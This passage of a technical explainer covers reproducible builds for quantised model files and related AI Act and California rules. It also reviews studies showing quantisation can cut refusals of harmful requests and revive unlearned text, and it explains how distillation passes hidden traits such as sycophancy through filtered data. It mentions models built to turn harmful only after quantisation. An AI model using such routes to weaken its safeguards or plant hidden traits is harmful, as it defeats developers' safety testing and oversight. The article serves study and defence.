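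The researchers then tried to rebuild published 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models, eight files in all. Using only the publisher's descriptions, they reproduced one. Part of the problem was that a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify the format. For some models, the publisher had stored certain weight matrices at 32 bits and others at 5, 6 or 8. The researchers found these choices by inspecting the files. After making the same choices and using the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven files exactly on the x86 computer and five on the ARM one. The eighth was made with an older version of llama.cpp whose output also depended on the particular processor used to compile it.

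An attempt to recreate one model's importance matrix failed, even with the same sample text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006 per cent, but quantising with the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the file. Publishers therefore need to supply the matrix itself, along with its hash.

As long as honest copies can differ for reasons nobody has recorded, there is room for someone to edit a file without anyone noticing.

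The proposed repair follows the practice of reproducible builds, in which independent people compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, achieves this for more than 96 per cent of its packages in continuous tests. For GGUF files, the proposal has four parts:

- llama.cpp would turn off the combined operation by default, and each file would record the software version and compiler settings.
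- Whoever quantises a model would sign a list of everything that went into the file, including hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix.
- Independent volunteers would repeat the quantisation and report in an append-only log whether their copy matched.
- Users would look up those reports instead of repeating the work.

Like translation validation, this checks each output rather than the software that produced it. A signature on the quantised file would not be enough by itself, because it shows who published the file but not which weights it came from. Checking a random sample of each file would save work but would usually miss differences confined to a few blocks. If 10 blocks in a million were wrong, checking 1 per cent of the blocks would find at least one of them about one time in ten.

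The change to llama.cpp was still pending in September 2026. Nearly all the evidence that the repair works comes from one publisher's files. Quantisation methods that run on graphics processors may need attestations from trusted hardware instead. The rebuild starts from the publisher's 16-bit copy, which the researchers traced back to the model developer's original weights for only one model. In that case, the conversion matched exactly.

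### What the law requires

The law mostly requires written descriptions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training process, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used and the results of evaluations. All these providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk.

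A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider if the modification uses enough computing power. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so a company would have to fine-tune it on roughly 2 trillion to reach the threshold. Most fine-tuning uses a very small fraction of that, and simple quantisation involves no training, so most people who modify models will not become providers under this test. Those who do become providers of an ordinary general-purpose model have to document only the modification.

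Two California laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data, and to post one again after a substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version. Its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations includes those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

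None of these laws requires a chain of hashes from a released file back to its parent model. A developer can meet the documentation duties and still leave users unable to confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the documents describe.

### What a complete record leaves open

Even a complete and accurate record proves only what was done to a model. For the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, it would identify the data, the settings and the models before and after fine-tuning, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm every training step. Neither would show that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

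Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors. A faithfully quantised copy of a harmful model would also pass the rebuild test, because the file came from the stated weights. To find out what the model learned, somebody still has to test its behaviour or examine its internals.

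## Whether quantisation does more than add noise

Developers usually test a model at full precision, with 16 bits per weight, but people with laptops and phones often run a 4-bit copy that somebody else made. Researchers disagree about whether the test results still apply to the copy. Some think rounding adds a small random error to every weight and the errors mostly cancel, so a copy with nearly the same quality score as the original should behave like it in other ways too. Others think rounding can shift particular behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, in ways that quality scores don't show.

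### How rounding error passes through a model

Every layer of a quantised model passes on the error from earlier layers and adds its own, which is the rounding error in its weights multiplied by the activations it receives. Each output is a sum of thousands of products, so many of these errors can cancel. If 4,096 products each have a random error of about 0.01, the sum will typically be off by √4,096 × 0.01 = 0.64, compared with about 41 if all the errors had the same sign.

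A few large activations can make the error much worse. An error of 0.004 in a weight changes the output by 0.0024 if the weight multiplies an activation of 0.6, but by 0.28 if the activation is 70. Some methods also round the activations. If a group contains 0.6, −0.8, 0.4 and 70, the 4-bit scale is 70/7 = 10, so the three small activations round to zero.

One remedy is to divide the large activation by 50 and make the weights that multiply it 50 times larger, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. The activations are then 0.6, −0.8, 0.4 and 1.4, the scale is 0.2, and the program can store them exactly as 3, −4, 2 and 7. But the enlarged weights are harder to round accurately. Other methods rotate the activations to spread a large value over many positions. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on Llama 3.1 8B with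 both weights and activations at 4 bits. Simple rounding raised the model's perplexity from 7.23 to 118.39, while a rotation method called QuaRot raised it only to 8.81.

Errors also build up as a model writes, because each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on models that read both images and text, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. With one quantisation method, the original and quantised models' predictions diverged 2.84 times as much after the models had chosen different tokens as they did on identical text. With another method, the ratio was 3.91. The divergence at a single token correlated only weakly (0.232) with how much a different choice there would affect later text.

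Many methods use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round. They try to minimise the error in each layer's output,

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where W contains the layer's weights, X contains the activations for the sample text and Q stands for rounding. Errors that matter only for other kinds of text have little effect on this total. Wee and colleagues calibrated on 128 samples of a standard Wikipedia dataset, in which a model has few occasions to refuse anything. When Fan and colleagues calibrated on text that the quantised model had written itself, its divergence from the original on such text fell by 31 to 43 per cent, though a simple version of this approach also cost about 2.5 points of accuracy.

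Some quantisation methods also fine-tune the model on the sample data. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, AQLM, on Llama 2 7B. The original model complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests. The 4-bit copy complied with 18.5 per cent when the sample data was ten harmless conversations, and with 77.4 per cent when it was ten harmful ones. The 8-bit figures were almost the same, at 17.1 and 75.3 per cent, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase and the rounding very little of it.

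### Comparing two versions layer by layer

To find where the error arises, a developer can run both versions on the same text and save the activations h after each layer. The relative error at layer ℓ is

‖h′_ℓ − h_ℓ‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖

where h′ comes from the quantised copy. A sudden rise at one layer suggests that its weights need more bits. Because this figure includes errors from earlier layers, the developer may also give the quantised layer the original model's activations, which isolates its own contribution. At the end of the network, the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities measures the combined effect. Neither figure identifies the behaviour that changed.

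JADR, a tool introduced in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), measures something closer to behaviour. It is designed to test how clearly a model's activations distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. For each layer, it takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, estimates how they would affect later output, and lists the 100 tokens they favour most. It then counts how many of these appear in a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality.

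The tool compares 313 dangerous prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. A layer's score is the chance that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no distinction. If layer 20 scored 0.90 in the original and 0.70 in the 4-bit copy, quantisation would have weakened the distinction there.

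Prosvirnin and colleagues applied JADR to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and reported different effects at different bit widths. JADR needs only one pass through the model for each prompt and no second model to judge answers. But a model can represent a request as dangerous and still comply with it, so the researchers also graded the models' answers.

### Quality scores and refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026), Kadadekar tested directly whether a good quality score can justify skipping safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats include seven levels of GGUF, plus AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that use calibration data to choose 4-bit values.

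In nine of the 51 combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by less than 2 or even rose. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. Five of them were:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
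| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Four of the nine gained more than 2 points in quality, so a developer who investigated every large change in quality would have noticed those four but missed the other five. None of the nine used Q4_K_M (GGUF's common 4-bit format) or a format with more bits. In those formats, the refusal rate as judged by a language model always changed by less than 3 points.

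The exact sizes of the falls are uncertain. No copy changed by more than 57 points according to the language-model judge, but the largest fall in the table is greater than that. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers from the study, all nine stayed in the category.

Wee and colleagues also argue that perplexity and safety come apart, but their own results give the opposing view some support. On Llama 3.1 8B, the methods with higher perplexity mostly had lower safety scores:

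| Version | Perplexity | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| CAQ (their own method) | 8.41 | 60.1 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6 |
| Simple rounding | 118.39 | 37.5 |

CAQ is the exception, with slightly worse perplexity than OSTQuant but a better safety score. However, that score is the model's accuracy on questions about safety. A model could answer them correctly and still comply with a harmful request, so this result doesn't contradict Kadadekar's.

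### Random changes of the same size

Even a large fall in refusals after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits doesn't show that rounding has a special effect, because any change that large might make the model refuse less. The right control is therefore a matched perturbation, which changes the weights by as much as rounding does but in a different pattern.

Kaya ran this experiment in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and fixed the main tests in advance (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, 2026). In the first test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which the model had to continue. In the second, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals, and wrote the whole answer itself.

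The 8-bit copies behaved much as expected if quantisation only adds noise. In the first test, 65 to 93 per cent of their answers differed in wording from the original's, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. But the verdicts changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful answers changed by at most 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

Two of the 4-bit results were different. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2 per cent of requests in the first test, up from 18.0 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreaks in the second test, down from 45.0 per cent. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (15.2 per cent, up from 9.5), so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no clear shift in either test.

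Kaya then built the controls for these two cases. If E is the rounding error, W + E is the 4-bit model and W − E is its mirror image. Other controls shuffled the errors within small groups of weights or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The figures are changes in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, first test | Llama-3.2-3B, second test |
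|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the actual error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the actual error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. This is good evidence that not every change of this size pushes these models in the same direction. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

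That conclusion is compatible with a version of the noise view. Reversing or doubling almost any small, fixed change to the weights should roughly reverse or double its effect, so a single sample of random noise would probably show the same pattern. The comparison between real rounding and random changes is more important, and rounding had a larger effect than all six random changes in both models. But if rounding were itself a random change, it would have a one-in-seven chance of having the largest effect, and Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared. One sample of random noise moved Llama by 6.5 points. Six samples are too few to tell whether rounding has a systematic effect or these two copies shifted by chance.

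Comparing formats doesn't settle this either. Three other 4-bit or mostly 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, including one made with AWQ, shifted in the same direction, by 4.1 to 8.0 points. These shifts may have a common cause, although two of the affected copies share most of their rounded weights. Q4_K_M didn't shift either model significantly. For Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ raised compliance with jailbreaks by 1.0 point, which was not significant, whereas in Kadadekar's study an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points fewer harmful requests. The prompts and files were different, so neither result reliably predicts how another copy will behave.

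Whatever their cause, the shifts matter to users because everyone who downloads a file gets the same rounding errors. If those errors happen to make the model misbehave, it misbehaves in the same way for all of them. A quality check could easily miss such a shift. With half the rounding error, Llama's average next-token loss on harmless answers rose by only 0.005, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

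Internal measurements weren't a reliable substitute for behavioural tests in either study. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. In Kadadekar's copies, the cosine similarity between this direction before and after quantisation stayed above 0.97, even where refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding moved both models along the refusal direction as expected, but changes that didn't affect behaviour also moved them along it.

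Kaya's models are small, and a language model judged most of the answers. Kaya provided the only human labels, which showed a larger shift for Qwen in the first test (19.4 points, 95 per cent interval 6.0 to 33.4).

### When unlearned information returns

Earlier work on unlearning gives clearer evidence that quantisation can do more than add noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter novels and used six methods to make them forget that text. Four of the methods also tried to preserve the model's other knowledge. After unlearning with those four, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

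The table shows how closely some of the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning, method GA_KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After unlearning, method NPO_GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so the return of the text is not a general effect of rounding.

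Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning methods that protect other knowledge move each weight only slightly, so rounding often erases the change. In their example, the largest weight in a group is 200, which puts neighbouring stored values 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves every weight by 1, and the weights are spread evenly between the stored values, about 64 per cent of weights will round to a different value at 8 bits but only 4 per cent at 4 bits.

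After 4-bit quantisation, the GA_KLR model's score on related knowledge that it was supposed to keep rose from 33.7 to 51.3, because rounding also undid some of the damage from unlearning. A developer looking only at that score would have been misled into thinking the copy had improved.

If this explanation is right, larger or more concentrated changes should survive. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network, the 4-bit GA_KLR model's score on the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but its score on related knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describe newer methods whose effects reportedly survive 4-bit quantisation. Before releasing a copy, a developer can check what share of the edited weights still have a different stored number after rounding, a measure from *Forgetting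 Only What Matters* (2026).

A late correction to a model's safety behaviour could disappear in the same way. Here too, a matched perturbation would show whether rounding specifically restores the old weights or whether the unlearning is so fragile that any disturbance undoes it.

### Testing the file that users run

Developers should test the quantised file as well as its source, because a test of the source can't detect a shift caused by rounding. They need both results to tell whether quantisation caused a problem. People can also deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. Using 8 bits where memory allows lowers the risk of an accidental shift, but doesn't remove the need to test.

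The original and quantised models should receive the same prompts, and there should be enough prompts to estimate the shift precisely. With 562 prompts, Kaya could only estimate that Qwen's shift was between 2.8 and 9.8 points. The verdict changed on 18 per cent of those prompts. At that rate, estimating the shift to within 2 points would take about 1,700 prompts.

A larger version of Kaya's experiment could decide the dispute. Researchers would choose the models, formats and behaviours in advance, without knowing which copies had shifted. For each quantised copy, they would make perhaps 200 copies with random changes of matching size and test them all on the same prompts. If rounding acts as noise, about 5 per cent of the quantised copies should fall among the most extreme 5 per cent of their random counterparts. A much higher share would mean that the pattern of rounding matters. The researchers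 should also record a quality score for every copy and check, on models they had set aside, whether any threshold on that score identifies the copies whose behaviour has shifted. The experiment should be practical for small models, since Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one desktop-class Apple processor.

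## Whether distillation passes on traits its data does not show

Since 2025, researchers have trained student models on nothing but lists of numbers from a teacher model and seen them take on the teacher's favourite animal. A company that distils a model can read the teacher's answers and remove any that look wrong before training the student on them, but these results suggest that even a careful filter may not keep out the teacher's other traits. Researchers disagree about why the traits pass on and how much this matters for distillation in practice.

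### Agreement with the teacher

Two ordinary checks run the teacher and the student on the same test text. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both give their highest score to the same next token. The other check averages the KL divergence over all N positions, where p_t and q_t are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position t:

(1/N) Σ_t KL(p_t‖q_t)

Both checks measure how closely the student copies the teacher, so a perfect score does not rule out faults copied from the teacher. As with KL divergence during training, an average also hides rare failures, such as a large divergence at the one position that determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

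Close agreement between student and teacher on one kind of input also does not show how the student will behave on another. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) demonstrates this with small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. A teacher and a student started from the same random weights. The researchers trained the teacher to read digits, then trained the student to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on images of digits, it read them with 55 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

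They then repeated the experiment, but removed the part of each training step that would have improved digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the curve showing divergence between student and teacher looked the same as before. Nobody could have told from that curve alone which student had acquired the teacher's skill.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in 2025, under the name subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves it went like this:

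1. They gave the teacher, Qwen 2.5 7B, a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else, until they had 10,000 answers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, without the instruction about wolves.
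4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that mentioned a wolf.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. The students' rates depended on the rank of the fine-tuning, which is the number of independent directions in the low-rank weight difference:

| Rank | Answers that mention a wolf |
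|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Comparing a student with the original model does not show whether training on any numbers would have had the same effect. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by also training students whose teacher had a neutral instruction. They extended the test beyond numbers to computer code, worked mathematics, lists of minerals or first names, and summaries of news stories. They removed references to the preferred animal with word rules and then with GPT-4.1 as a judge. Some preference still passed to the student in every kind of task, but unevenly. For example, a liking for whales passed on through summaries almost every time, but a liking for giraffes did not pass on at all.

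A student may pick up the subject of its teacher's preference but not the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a Qwen model that handles both text and images. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 per cent of answers. The figure was 42 per cent for students whose teacher was told to love cats, and 39 per cent for students whose teacher was told to hate them. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 per cent when the teacher hated it.

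*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to what the teacher preferred, rather than the same thing. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss its effect on the student.

### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output, whatever the input, "necessarily moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space", as Egan and colleagues put it. The proof assumes that the teacher and student started from the same weights, that training changed the teacher only slightly, and that the student takes a single step from those weights.

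A sketch for a squared-error loss shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ_T be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J hold the sensitivity of each output to each weight at the starting point. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. A gradient step of size η to close that gap changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

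Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step towards some trait, the student's step either moves the student towards that trait or leaves it where it was.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a trait whose strength is 3w₁ + w₂. Training changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), which strengthens the trait by 1. On a prompt about numbers, the model's output is w₁ − w₂, so the teacher's output rises by 0.2. A student that takes a step of size 0.5 to match the teacher's output changes its weights by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight falls while the teacher's rose, but its trait still strengthens by 3(0.1) − 0.1 = 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's gain.

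If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between them, and the student's sensitivities differ from the teacher's. The product is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

The theorem covers only one training step, whereas real training takes thousands. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that 78 per cent of the training steps helped digit reading. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so most of the students learned a good deal from a very weak effect repeated over many steps.

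It also leaves open how much of a trait will pass. If the teacher's change barely affects the outputs that the student copies, almost none of the trait will pass. For comparison with quantum networks, Zhang and Chen (2026, *Quantum Subliminal Learning*) trained classical networks on pictures of digits and clothing, then taught the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. The students copied only the teachers' digit scores on pictures of digits. Narrow networks picked up about 40 per cent of the confusion, wider ones less, and convolutional networks (a standard design for images) practically none.

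The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the wolf experiment, which needs a different explanation. A teacher with only a system prompt has exactly the student's starting weights, so the student has no different weights to move towards.

### A steering vector hidden in the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer one. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards some trait. Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love cats works much like one. They measured it by averaging over many prompts x:

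v_teacher = average of [ h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

Here h stands for the original model's activations. The vector v_student is likewise the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's when both are given the neutral instruction.

This explains how numbers can pass on a preference. Adding the vector makes the model more likely to write "cat", but it also slightly changes the probabilities of other tokens, in ways specific to that model. Suppose it raises the chance of the number 087 from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 numbers, 087 would appear about 110 times instead of 100, which nobody would notice. A filter removes every "cat" but leaves hundreds of these small shifts. The student can reproduce them all by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

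Several tests support the account. During training, v_student aligned more and more closely with v_teacher, while for students of a neutral teacher the cosine similarity with v_teacher stayed at about 0.1. Adding v_student to the original model's activations gave it the preference without any training. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost no preference for cats.

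If this account is right, distillation shouldn't pass on a preference for an animal whose vector doesn't change the original model's preferences when added directly. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effect of adding the vector and the effect of distillation. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. The vectors don't account for everything, since adding the cat vector to Qwen gave a weaker liking for cats than fine-tuning did.

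### A teacher from another family

If the small shifts are specific to one model, a student from another family should pick up little of the trait from them. Blank and colleagues tested part of this with Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B. A model's own steering vector reliably helped it predict numbers that it had written with the matching trait. Olmo's vectors made Olmo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training on those numbers would not push Olmo towards learning the vector.

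*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It likens the teacher to a random network, which scrambles its input in a way that only a network with the same weights can trace back. This would also explain why earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers in each answer or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal.

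The theorem doesn't cover the most familiar use of distillation, training a smaller student, because a smaller model can't start from the same weights as its teacher. But companies also train new versions of a model on an older version's answers, and they sometimes build the student's starting weights from the teacher's.

Traits can sometimes cross between different models too. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite recent work in which this happened when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. In their own experiments, they used a small Olmo model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic increased its preference for the chosen answer, and kept the top 25,000. Training on these made four unrelated models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. No teacher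 had written the answers for this purpose, so avoiding teachers from the same family would not protect a developer from this kind of selection.

### Full fine-tuning and other conflicts

The wolf experiment used low-rank fine-tuning. When Nief and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, the effect vanished, and they conclude that the low-rank method produces it. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Their students did still learn steering vectors under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently.

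Other results don't fit the idea that low rank is essential. The digit networks learned from their teachers with no low-rank restriction. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect by training only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into the model's first activations. This produced the effect even in Llama models that had shown very little of it before. The training method clearly matters, but rank is probably only one of the reasons.

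Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues saw transfer with methods such as Adam that scale each weight's step separately, but not with plain gradient descent. They mention that other researchers got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but they could not reproduce this result themselves.

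Whether a student shows the trait also depends on its system prompt. The best wolf student in the table was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and its rate fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues left that prompt out of the test. Another student reached 97.9 per cent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT during both training and testing. This makes the effect fragile, as they say, but a tester who uses the wrong system prompt could also clear a student that would show the trait to its users.

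### Finding a trait nobody has named

A developer who suspects a teacher of having some unwanted trait usually doesn't know which one to test for. Three methods from 2026 try to find it from different material:

| Method | What the inspector needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | the distillation data and the base model's weights | number lists, four animals, five runs each | 18 of 20 runs named the animal |
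| Weight lens | the student's weight difference and the base model | 30 students with an animal or colour preference | trait in the top ten of 12,688 words for all 30, and first for 24 |
| STIFLE | the base model and several varied datasets from one teacher | ten kinds of task, animal preferences | removing the direction it found suppressed the preference without harming the task |

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best explains the data. In theory, no other prompt predicts a prompted teacher's answers better than the one the teacher was given. SALVE first trains 128 artificial token vectors to act as the prompt, then asks the model to repeat its instructions in words. It builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers. For the cat data, it produced an instruction describing an assistant with "a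 profound love for cats". Seven standard prompt-search methods never produced a prompt naming the animal, and the closest earlier method did so in 7 of 20 runs.

A developer can use SALVE before training any student. It identified the animal even in data that had not changed the student, which suggests that the trait was in the data but the student had failed to learn it. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point as students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

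The weight lens, from Amjith and colleagues, needs none of the data. For each word w on a list, it takes the direction τ_w that represents the word in the base model and measures how strongly the weight differences write along it:

s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

If a matrix has 0.3 and 0.3 in its top row and zeros in its bottom row, a word along the first output scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and a word along the second scores 0. The near misses were close in meaning, with "kitten" ranked first for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Ranking possible answers by how likely the student was to give them put the trait first for at most 17 students, even with only 30 options.

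Some word always comes first, even when a student has no trait, so the lens also needs a threshold for deciding whether a trait is present. Amjith and colleagues set one that flagged 90 per cent of the students with a trait and none of the ten neutral students. With only ten neutral students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. There may also be no single word that matches a habit such as hiding the influence of a hint.

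In STIFLE, Egan and colleagues assume that a teacher puts its trait into everything it writes to about the same extent, while different tasks draw on different skills. Suppose three datasets move the student by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 4 along a skill's. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by the variance across datasets gives 200 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the result mostly reflects the trait.

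Egan and colleagues computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. To learn what the direction meant, they pushed the student's weights far along it, and the student began to mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. The test favoured their method because the teacher had the same instruction for every dataset, which makes the trait unusually consistent. A backdoor that depends on a trigger might not be as consistent. They used one model and rank-8 fine-tuning, and they warn that their method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find.

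### Filters, records and a decisive study

Filtering still catches traits that show in the text. A filter for creature words would have removed the goblins from OpenAI's fine-tuning data. But filtering can't remove a preference spread over thousands of slightly altered probabilities, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not identify the preferred animal from the number lists. Having an unrelated model reword the answers may remove more, though it could also lower their quality.

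A lineage record lists every dataset the teacher generated and shows whether the teacher and student share a base model, which is the best available guide to the risk. It does not describe the teacher's traits. Inspecting the student can reveal a trait whatever its source, but behavioural tests detect it only with the right question and system prompt, and the weight lens has so far found only traits with simple names.

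Experiments on language models whose weights outsiders can examine have mostly used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, simple preferences and low-rank training. A developer could test whether commercial distillation carries the same risk by training two versions of a large teacher model to differ only in one realistic trait, such as sycophancy. Both would answer the same few million ordinary prompts, and the usual filters would remove anything suspicious. The developer would then use full fine-tuning to train students on each set of answers, some starting from the teachers' base model and some from a different one, and test them for the trait under several system prompts.

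Each teacher would need to write several datasets, because Nief and colleagues found that random variation in the data affected the result much more than random variation in training. Detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800 answers from each student in a pair. If the sycophantic teacher's students were consistently more sycophantic, filtering the data would not be enough. If this happened only when teacher and student shared a base model, choosing a teacher from another family would be a reasonable defence. If neither group showed a difference, developers could treat subliminal learning mainly as a risk of low-rank fine-tuning.

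## How far learned changes can be read

Researchers can recover the name of a student model's favourite animal from its weights, but few changes can be described in one word. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model agree with customers' false claims about refunds, write shorter answers and refuse fewer dangerous requests. The description "It talks more about refunds" might be true, but it leaves out almost everything a developer needs to know. A complete and useful description would cover every change large enough to matter and let somebody who had never run the model predict how it will answer new prompts.

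Developers rarely have a full specification of what a stage such as fine-tuning should change, so they have little to check a description of the learned changes against. Researchers therefore test their methods mostly on model organisms, which are models in which they have deliberately planted known changes.

### Averaging the change in activations

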